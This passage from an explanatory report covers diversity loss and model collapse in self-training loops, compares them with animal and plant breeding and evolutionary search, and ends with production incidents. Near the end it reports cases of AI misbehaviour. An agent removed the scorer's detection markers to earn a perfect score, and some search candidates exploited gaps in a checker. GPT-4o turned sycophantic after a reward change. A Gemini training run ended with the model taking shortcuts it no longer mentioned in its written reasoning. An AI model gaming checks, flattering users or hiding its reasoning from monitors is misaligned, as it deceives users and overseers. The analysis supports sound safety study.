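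The theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many strategies are enough. A model can also concentrate on one method per problem and stay accurate, provided that each method works. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 fell by 4.6 percentage points over the last fifteen epochs while pass@1 hardly changed.

The study also offers a warning signal, which measures how much the sampled answers push the model in the same direction. In the GRPO run used as an illustration, this signal crossed its alarm threshold before accuracy collapsed, but so early in training that it gave little indication of when the collapse would come.

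Accuracy can also collapse in other ways. In one of Yu, Li and Wu's runs, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once almost every attempt failed, the rewards could no longer guide the model back. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures could easily mistake this for a loss of strategies.

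### What pass@k misses

Much of the evidence about range relies on pass@k, which usually checks only final answers. The larger k is, the more lucky guesses can raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. A base model may therefore look better than its trained version partly because its guesses are more varied.

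To check whether the base models' advantage came from guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, and its reasoning was valid at least once on 23 of them. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing does not seem to explain the advantage, although these samples are small.

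Guessing is a bigger problem in multiple-choice tests. Ba and colleagues' comparison includes two such tests among its six benchmarks: GPQA, with four options per question, and CommonsenseQA, with five. Choosing at random would give a pass@16 of 99% on GPQA and 97% on CommonsenseQA, higher than any of the models scored. On these tests, a higher pass@16 may only mean that the model changes its answer more often. The main finding does not depend on guessing between options, because without these two tests the evolution strategy still has the highest average pass@32 for all three models and GRPO the lowest, with a gap of one to three percentage points.

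A low pass@k can also reflect bad formatting. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of a model's boxed results, not just in the expected place, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Part of what RLVR appears to teach early on may therefore be how to present an answer, which can raise pass@256 without teaching the model any new mathematics.

Even a genuine success among 256 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it, for example with a proof checker or a good test suite. Without such a check, the user has to choose by majority vote or some other score, and a correct answer that appears only once will usually not be chosen. In that setting, a model that has lost rare solutions but produces common ones more reliably may be the better choice.

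## Retraining on model output across generations

Experiments on model collapse have no scorer, so each model trains on the previous model's unfiltered output. They are a control case for the loops described above.

### How a rare output disappears

As calculated earlier, 100 samples have about a 37% chance of missing an output whose probability is 1%. If the output is missed, a new model that copies the sample proportions exactly gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. If it appears once, its probability stays at 1% and it faces the same risk in the next generation. The chance that the output has been lost is 53% after two generations and about 84% after ten.

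Larger samples retain more of the rare outputs, but they can still miss the rarest. A sample of 1,000 almost always includes an output with a 1% probability, but has a 37% chance of missing one with a 0.1% probability. Real neural networks don't copy the sample's proportions exactly and may give some probability to outputs they have not seen, which can slow the loss of diversity or introduce new errors.

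Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They identify three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training procedures that fail to find the best fit. Rare outputs disappear in early collapse. By late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

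They also proved that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of draws from the previous generation's distribution, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, though this can be slow. With 100 draws per generation, the variance typically takes about 70 generations to halve.

One experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing a dataset of the same size to train the next generation. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

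When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. But these models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

### Narrowing that comes from how the loop samples

The OPT experiment had no scorer, but it generated its training data with beam search, which is a kind of selection. Beam search compares several continuations and keeps the most probable, so the data was less varied than what the model could produce.

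In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, then repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of its answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds, while its accuracy on a separate test hardly changed. The loop trained on each answer twice and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. When the researchers removed both features, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats at the start and 0.296 four rounds later, but they ran this version only once.

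This fits a short calculation. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution p, the average gradient is

Σ p(y)·∇log p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Training therefore has no systematic tendency to narrow the model. It can still lose rare outputs through random steps, but five rounds may be too few to show this, and average entropy says little about rare outputs. Much of the rapid narrowing in such experiments may therefore come from avoidable choices, with slower losses from finite samples underneath.

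### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Many collapse experiments discard the old data after each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all of it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, and a fresh model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the data so far. Test error rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

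The accumulated datasets were also larger, but their size alone did not explain the result. When the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

In linear regression, error stays bounded if each generation's data are added to the earlier data instead of replacing them. Each generation adds fresh noise to the labels, but the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch did. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error.

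| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's test error. The original data make up 1% of the accumulated set by generation 100, but they still limit the error.

Rare outputs can disappear even when the error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories. If model collapse is defined as a loss of rare outputs, those models had partly collapsed.

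Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, some of which contradict each other. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic forecasts unrealistic because developers keep some of their old data, but they accept that the threat to rare data is real. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so *Position* is not an independent endorsement of it.

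Training each generation on all the data accumulated so far requires ever larger training runs. *Collapse or Thrive* tested a version in which data accumulate but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of staying stable. A self-improving loop that trains only on its latest round of outputs is closer to replacing data than to accumulating it, so the stability seen with full accumulation may not apply to it.

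### Fresh human text alongside rewritten text

*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) studied a mixture of the two designs. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the previous training data, and the researchers added one new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% at the first stage to about a sixth at the last. The researchers tested two models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama and Gemma families.

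Truncated cross-entropy, a proposed defence, ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable text, which should contain more of the rare material.

The main claim is that truncated training lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses. The figure comes from a test of how well a Llama model retained the first batch of text, which was rewritten at every stage. The model had to assign a higher probability to a true continuation than to a false one, and the researchers counted accuracy below 75% as failure. Ordinary training failed between the first and second rewriting, and truncated training failed after about three. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times, so the exact factor is uncertain.

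The new method gave less protection on the broader benchmarks. On Wikipedia text, the Llama model's average across three tests fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with ordinary training and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the new method. The new method stayed ahead throughout, but both lost about the same amount. Its lead on recall of the training text did grow, from 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. The models also trained for up to ten epochs per stage, and Sumit and colleagues' results suggest that such repetition may have caused some of the narrowing.

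### What filtering adds

Chen and colleagues' survey links model collapse in self-improving loops to weak checking. Better checking can remove errors before they pass to the next generation, but it cannot stop finite samples from missing correct outputs that are rare.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the check has to be in a simple case with two possible labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct one, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means

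p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the theory predicts perfect accuracy below this threshold and zero accuracy above it. Suppose 70 of 100 labels are wrong and the verifier keeps all 30 correct ones. If it also keeps 40% of the wrong ones, 28 wrong labels remain, fewer than the correct ones, and training succeeds. If it keeps half of the wrong ones, 35 remain and training fails.

Feng and colleagues also trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its answers were accurate to within 1% about a fifth of the time. A new model trained on ten million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original, although the original had seen only 200,000 examples. Training only on the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

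A verifier that accepted about half of the wrong answers was still just good enough to match the original. Only about a third of the answers it kept were correct, so the threshold for two labels does not apply directly. Numerical errors can differ between matrices and perhaps partly cancel.

A stronger model is not always better at selecting training data. In another experiment, Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, and Llama-3 selected which to keep. Although Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself, its selections helped no more than random ones. Llama-2's own selections helped more, possibly because they favoured summaries that were easy to learn. The articles also added information from outside the loop, since most had not been in Llama-2's original training data.

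Self-selection has a weaker record when the questions stay the same. Fu, Wang and colleagues proved in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (2025) that keeping the outputs a model is most confident about can prevent collapse under their assumptions. When Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of their model's answers, the model became even more overconfident, though they tested this only once. Both findings can be true because a bound on error does not guarantee that the model's confidence stays accurate.

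### Repeated filtering draws the model towards the verifier

Feng and colleagues filtered the data only once. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated filtering and retraining. In their model, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts data close enough to it. Each round reduces the distance between the trained model and that estimate by some factor. Sampling noise disappears if the amount of verified data keeps growing.

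Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| Many | 11.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rounds improve the model, and later rounds undo only part of that gain, so the final model is still better than the first. If the verifier's estimate were 13, the model would end up worse than it started, and if it were 10, the model would keep improving. With a stricter verifier, the process reaches the verifier's estimate sooner but ends in the same place. Early improvement is therefore poor evidence that more rounds will help.

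Yi and colleagues tested this with a generator of handwritten digits first trained on 500 real images. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the best tenth of the generator's output for each digit. Quality improved quickly and then levelled off. After 40 rounds of retraining, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without filtering, the images deteriorated severely, and with weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

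The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to lost variety. The original 500 images contained a limited range of styles, and the verifier rejected unusual images too often. They had to filter each digit separately because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated the training data. Filtering restored the quality that unfiltered retraining destroys, but it also introduced a new way to lose rare outputs.

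### When some of the selectors want a worse model

People who choose outputs may also be dishonest. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays users to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They extend Ferbach and colleagues' analysis by letting a fraction φ of users choose according to a different reward. Write w for exp(r) under the honest reward and v for the same quantity under the malicious one. When users choose from many outputs, the average of w changes in each round by

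(1 − φ)·Var(w)/E[w] + φ·Cov(w, v)/E[v]

The first term is never negative. If malicious users' preferences correlate positively with those of honest users, the second term is positive and the model still improves. If the correlation is negative, the model can stop improving or get worse.

Suppose honest users favour output A over output B by two to one, and the model starts by producing each equally often. If all users are honest, the model eventually produces only A. If 30% are attackers who favour B by nine to one, A's share settles at about 49%. The attackers' stronger preference cancels out the majority's milder one, which prevents the model from improving but preserves the variety of its output.

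Mixing in real data limits how far the model can move, but Wei and Zhang conclude that it is not a sufficient defence. With a negative correlation, their guarantee that the loop does better than the real data no longer holds, though this does not prove that every such loop will do worse.

### How much outside data is enough?

Published answers on how much training data must come from outside the loop range from almost none to nearly all. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single outside data point could be enough to prevent collapse. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, cautions that this result applies to a specific set of models that differ from realistic neural networks. At the other extreme, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving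 as its training data grow.

These results concern different kinds of failure. A single outside point can keep a model from producing the same thing forever, but it may not protect the model's rare outputs. In the first example above, an output with a 1% probability vanished from the sample. If each generation included one new draw from the original distribution, that output would take 100 generations on average to reappear, and it could easily disappear again. The 0.1% result is about a model failing to benefit from more data, which can happen without the model losing anything it already does.

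Outside information can also enter through the verifier. Yi and colleagues trained their generator on only 500 real images, but their verifier, which was trained on 60,000, influenced every round. Counting only the real images in the generator's training set would greatly understate how much outside data the loop used. A proof checker adds information without adding any examples. The added information can also be harmful, as when a biased judge repeatedly makes the model worse.

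Researchers have established no general rule for how many human choices or verifier checks can replace one real example. How many of each a loop needs depends on how rare the outputs worth keeping are, how many samples each round uses, and what errors the verifier makes. A developer who cares about a case that occurs 0.1% of the time has to track it directly, because average test error can stay level after the case has disappeared.

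## Long-run selection in animal and plant breeding and in evolutionary search

Wolf and colleagues refreshed their reward model over four rounds, and Sumit and colleagues retrained their model for five. Most published experiments with language-model loops are about as short. Breeders have repeated a similar cycle of measuring, selecting and reproducing for much longer. Breeders at the University of Illinois selected maize for kernel oil content over more than a hundred generations.

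### How much of a selected difference the offspring keep

Breeders predict their progress with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and the response, R, is how far their offspring exceed it. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the additive effects of genes. Suppose a flock of chickens averages 2,000 grams, the breeder keeps birds averaging 2,400 grams, and heritability is 0.3. Then S is 400 grams, R is 0.3 × 400 = 120 grams, and the offspring will average 2,120 grams. The other 280 grams of the parents' advantage came from feed, luck and other factors that their chicks do not inherit. Heritability corresponds to the fraction Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) in the theory of noisy scores.

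Selection also reduces the variance it depends on. If the breeder keeps the heaviest fifth of this flock, the genetic variance among the parents is about 23% lower than in the whole flock. But in a large population where many genes have small effects, half of the original variance comes from how each parent's genes are reshuffled, and selection does not reduce that half. The variance among the offspring is therefore only 12% lower, and after a few generations it settles at about 17% below its starting point. Geneticists call this reduction the Bulmer effect. Small populations also lose gene variants permanently through drift.

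### Hens scored one at a time or by the cage

Egg producers often keep hens in shared cages, where the birds may injure or kill one another. Suppose an aggressive hen lays ten more eggs a year than average, but each of her eleven cagemates lays five fewer because of her. Her cage produces 45 fewer eggs overall, so a breeder who scores whole cages will reject her, but one who scores hens individually will keep her.

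In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir tested the second approach on White Leghorns, starting in 1982. He housed each sire's family together and selected or rejected the whole family. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper of the same title, describe the criterion as survival and egg production. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

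Most of that gain came from hens living longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the daily laying rate rose from 52% to 68%. Longer survival alone would have brought the total to about 181 eggs per hen, compared with about 115 from the higher laying rate alone.

The experiment had no line selected on individual performance, so it does not measure how much harm individual scoring does. Muir's unselected control hens lived in single cages, so the experiment also does not show how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection. But the results show that selecting on a group score can quickly improve a trait that no single bird has. Scoring answers one at a time can similarly miss properties of the whole set, such as the repetition in the stories described earlier.

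### Dairy cattle bred for milk

American Holsteins gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, an increase of 79%. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. A line of Holsteins that the University of Minnesota had kept unselected since 1964 helps separate the effects of selection from those of better feeding or busier farms. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that this line's milk yield and fertility did not change. A second line, selected for milk under the same management, followed the national trend in both.

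This is strong evidence that selecting for milk caused the decline in fertility. According to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*, a generation took about six years for bulls and four for cows before 2009, so the decline over forty years of selection took only about eight generations.

Ma and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the animals' DNA and found that about 40% of the genetic markers they examined had changed in frequency by at least ten percentage points. In the affected regions that contained fertility genes, variants that raised milk yield were especially likely to lower fertility. The team concluded that selection for milk had also made variants that harm fertility more common. Their list of individual genes is less certain, because each region contains many genes and any of them could have been the target of selection.

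Fertility was missing from the score partly because it was hard to measure. VanRaden (2004) notes that farms had recorded it for years, but nobody evaluated it routinely because its heritability was low. McWhorter (2025), in *Udderly Important*, puts the heritability of daughter pregnancy rate, the share of eligible cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period, at 1.4%, so one cow's record is a very poor guide to her genes. Averaging the records of a bull's daughters gives a better estimate of his. By the standard formula, records from 100 daughters would capture about 26% of the genetic variation in this trait, and records from 1,000 about 78%.

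The official American breeding index now includes fertility. USDA (2025) gives the weight of each trait in successive versions:

| Version | Milk, fat and protein yield | Daughter pregnancy rate | Cow and heifer conception rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | – | – |
| 1994 | 74% | – | – |
| 2003 | 55% | 7% | – |
| 2010 | 35% | 11% | – |
| 2025 | 39% | 3% | 3% |

UW–Madison Extension describes Holsteins as healthier and more fertile than they were 15 years ago, even though milk production has kept rising. The newest figures are more mixed. McWhorter compares the genetic merit of Holsteins born in 2015 and 2020. The later cows pass on an extra 752 pounds of milk, and their merit for conception rate is 0.45 percentage points higher for cows and 0.94 points higher for heifers. But their merit for daughter pregnancy rate is 0.21 points lower, and this measure fell in all six breeds.

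Some of that fall may come from how fertility is measured. Daughter pregnancy rate assumes that farmers start inseminating a cow a fixed time after calving, but many now choose to wait longer. The evidence for the recovery is also weaker than that for the decline, because it has no unselected line for comparison. Still, the experience supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical result that people can limit the damage from an omitted feature by revising the score. USDA expects selection on the 2025 index to leave daughter pregnancy rate almost unchanged over a decade while milk yield keeps rising. The index is still a proxy, since it estimates lifetime profit and, as USDA notes, assigns no monetary value to animal welfare.

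Adding traits to the index does not protect genetic diversity. After genetic testing had let breeders choose bulls at a younger age, average inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, measured by long stretches of DNA that are identical on both copies of a chromosome. Ma and colleagues found no variant that selection had fixed completely, so the breed has become less diverse but still has genetic variation.

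### A century of selection on maize

The Illinois maize experiment is the best test of whether selection must exhaust genetic variation. Cyril Hopkins began it in 1896 with one maize variety, Burr's White. He and his successors bred separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein, usually keeping about one ear in five. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that oil in the high-oil line rose from about 4.7% of the kernel to 22.4% after 100 generations. Protein in the high-protein line rose from 10.9% to about 27%. Both final values were far outside the range of ordinary maize.

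The low lines stopped responding to selection, probably because they had reached a physical limit. Oil in the low-oil line fell almost to zero. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, the low-protein line was presumably at the minimum protein content a seed needs to be viable.

In the high-oil line, realised heritability, the share of the selection differential that appears in the next generation, fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in later ones. The yearly gain fell much less, from 2.2 to 1.6 grams per kilogram, so by the breeder's equation the selection differential must have grown from about 4 to about 20 grams per kilogram. It grew because the ears differed more from one another. Dudley also reports no significant change in genetic variance between generations 69 and 98 in either high line, although the breeders' records implied heavy inbreeding.

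The high-protein line eventually levelled off. Heller (2018), in *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*, found no upward trend between 1978 and 2017. This need not contradict Dudley's report of a clear increase in protein between generations 67 and 99, because much of that increase could have come before 1978. Surprisingly, protein content still varied as much from ear to ear as it ever had. In one line, breeders reversed selection at the hundredth generation, and protein fell more than twice as fast as it did in the line still selected for high protein. Protein fell faster still in a second reversed line, though an accidental cross may have contributed. A training loop can therefore stop improving while it still has plenty of variation, so a plateau in the score is poor evidence that diversity has been lost.

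Geneticists have proposed several sources for the variation that kept the response going.

*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, none accounting for more than 2%. Dudley estimates that the favourable variants began at a frequency of about 20%. A variant contributes the most variance at a frequency of 50%, and the same amount at 80% as at 20%, so selection can raise its frequency from 20% to 80% without reducing the variance. With 50 such genes, the chance that a given plant in the original field carried two favourable copies of every one was about 1 in 10⁷⁰. Sexual reproduction could produce combinations that no plant in the starting population had.

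Because genes interact, a variant with no effect in one genetic background can matter in another. As selection changes the background, it can expose hidden differences. Dudley found support for this in several crosses between lines, which had less oil or protein than the average of their parents.

When the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the gain in protein per generation nearly doubled. Presumably, genetic variants that had made little difference in poorer soil had a larger effect once the plants had more nitrogen.

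**New mutations.** It is hard to separate mutation from the other sources of variation in the Illinois records. In a different experiment, breeders selected for flowering time in highly inbred maize, which had little variation at the start. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* concludes that new mutations probably supplied a constant input of variance.

These sources made the response to selection hard to forecast. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) found that extending past trends gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least nine of twelve cases, and that a selection-response formula also generally did poorly.

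The maize also shows that a proxy can fail even when variation survives. Hopkins originally wanted to raise protein to improve food and animal feed. Heller reports that the proteins that increased most were alpha-zeins, which lack several essential amino acids. Total protein nearly tripled, but much of the increase had limited nutritional value.

### Searching for novelty

Evolutionary computing applies selection to programs, designs or robot controllers. A population can fill up with copies of an early leader before the search has found anything good, which researchers call premature convergence. Suppose 1,000 candidates compete in random pairs and the winner of each contest is copied into the next generation. If a single best candidate survives its first few rounds, its copies will make up about 64% of the population after ten generations and 98% after twelve. Random changes to the copies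 then produce only candidates similar to that one.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that a seemingly sensible score can badly mislead an evolutionary search. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, this led them into dead ends near the exit, because the correct route first took them away from it. The other version, novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished. It solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the version that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 3.

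Distance to the exit was a poor proxy for progress along the route, so the result partly illustrates over-optimisation. Measuring distance along the corridors would not have drawn robots into dead ends, but writing such a measure requires knowing the solution. The enclosed maze also helped novelty search by limiting where robots could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score well for novelty by moving further and further outside, and novelty search rarely succeeded.

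Quality-diversity algorithms look for candidates that score well and differ from one another. The best-known, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid by chosen features and keeps the highest scorer in each cell. For programs, the features might be length and memory use. A new program competes only with the one already in its cell, so a fast, long program cannot displace a slower, short one. The grid preserves only differences in the chosen features, so one based on length and memory use could still lose every program that uses a particular mathematical idea.

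### Programs that evolve through language models

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use language models to write new variants of programs. A language model can make purposeful changes, whereas older methods made random ones, but it can also repeat familiar ideas, so all three systems keep other candidates as well as the current best.

FunSearch divides its programs among separate populations, called islands, which evolve independently so that one early success cannot take over the whole search. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a strong program from a surviving island. This spreads good ideas but also discards whatever was distinctive about the weaker islands. AlphaEvolve combines islands with an archive inspired by MAP-Elites.

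The Darwin Gödel Machine favours coding agents that score well and have few descendants when it selects parents, but it can select any working agent in its archive. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The ancestors of its best agent included versions that scored lower than their parents, which a search that kept only improvements would have discarded.

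Its developers also ran a version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, and it did much worse. The archive was therefore useful, but variety may not be the reason, since the simplified version also couldn't return to an earlier agent after a bad change. Testing a search that always resumed from the best agent so far would help separate these explanations. AlphaEvolve also did worse when its developers kept giving the language model the same initial program, but that comparison measures the benefit of building on earlier results, not of islands.

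Chen and colleagues attribute diversity collapse in self-improving systems to weak evaluators. Program-evolution systems have evaluators near the top of Chen and colleagues' ranking, yet their designers still found it worthwhile to add mechanisms that preserve variety. This suggests that weak evaluators are at most part of the explanation.

An archive does not fix a faulty score. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve have reported candidates that exploited loose numerical tolerances or other gaps in a checking program without solving the intended problem. In a Darwin Gödel Machine experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. If many kinds of program can exploit a loophole, every cell of a quality-diversity archive may end up holding a different program that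 does so.

### Where the comparison with gradient training fails

Program archives resemble breeding more closely than language-model training does. They store each candidate separately, so changing one doesn't affect the rest. Gradient training adjusts weights that produce all of a model's outputs, so reinforcing one answer can change many others.

Training also has no counterpart to the genetic reshuffling that renewed variation in the maize. A model may combine ideas from two solutions, but nothing guarantees that retraining will restore half of the original variation in each round. The Illinois record shows that selection need not exhaust variation, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a language model over a hundred rounds.

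Gradient training may also exploit a bad score faster than breeding does, because it uses the score to compute how to change every weight, while breeders can choose only among the animals or plants that chance has produced.

Finally, animals and plants must survive and reproduce, whatever trait the breeder selects for. A cow that cannot conceive leaves no calves, however much milk she gives, and a seed that does not germinate leaves no descendants. This limits how far selection for milk or oil can damage fertility or viability. A model's output has no such requirement, so when a model grades its own output, even meaningless text can shape the next update.

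## Reports from production training and deployed models

One outside check on deployed models is that users can complain about bad output and the company can withdraw the model. Companies' accounts of such episodes show that faulty rewards cause problems in full-sized models with real users and commercial training methods. The accounts are weaker evidence of what caused each problem, because a company usually changes several things in one update and seldom trains a comparison model.

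Chen and colleagues think selective publication affects the most advanced work in particular. It could distort the record in either direction, because a company may keep quiet about a serious failure and write up a harmless, funny one. Published cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are.

### A reward based on users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

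OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a useful proxy because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

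Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the old reward scores a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.1 points relative to the candid one. With any one change, the candid reply still scores higher, but with all three, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.1. A company that tested the changes separately would approve all of them.

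The combined model also looked good in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model.

The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it had the same blind spot as the new reward. Collecting fresh labels corrected the proxy in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but it would probably not have helped here, because new ratings from the same users would also favour agreement.

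OpenAI gives no reward curves and describes no training run without the feedback signal, so readers cannot tell from its account how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is clearer that the model moved away from OpenAI's published guidelines, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, while users' approval stayed high.

### A habit that outlived its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a scoring error that passed from one model to the next. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. A small bias can produce a rise of this size. In Ferbach and colleagues' idealised loop, a rare word that earned an extra 0.1 of reward in each of ten rounds would become about 170% more common.

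After releasing GPT-5.4, the company traced most of the goblin mentions to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. They averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as other responses did.

The instructions explained part of this. To check the rewards, OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This is better evidence than the sycophancy account offers, because the comparison holds the task constant. But it does not isolate the effect of the words, since outputs that contain them may also be more playful in ways that the reward was meant to encourage.

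OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them, presumably because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. The company also used some of its models' responses as examples for later fine-tuning, which could strengthen the habit. It found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

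In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a faulty reward does not remove its effects if the outputs it favoured are still in the training data. OpenAI does not say how many fine-tuning examples were affected or compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained on filtered data, so the size of the effect from the training data is unknown.

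Mentions of goblins do little harm, and anyone can find them by searching for the word. An overconfident tone could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find.

### Shortcuts that disappeared from the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would therefore have overestimated how well the penalty worked.

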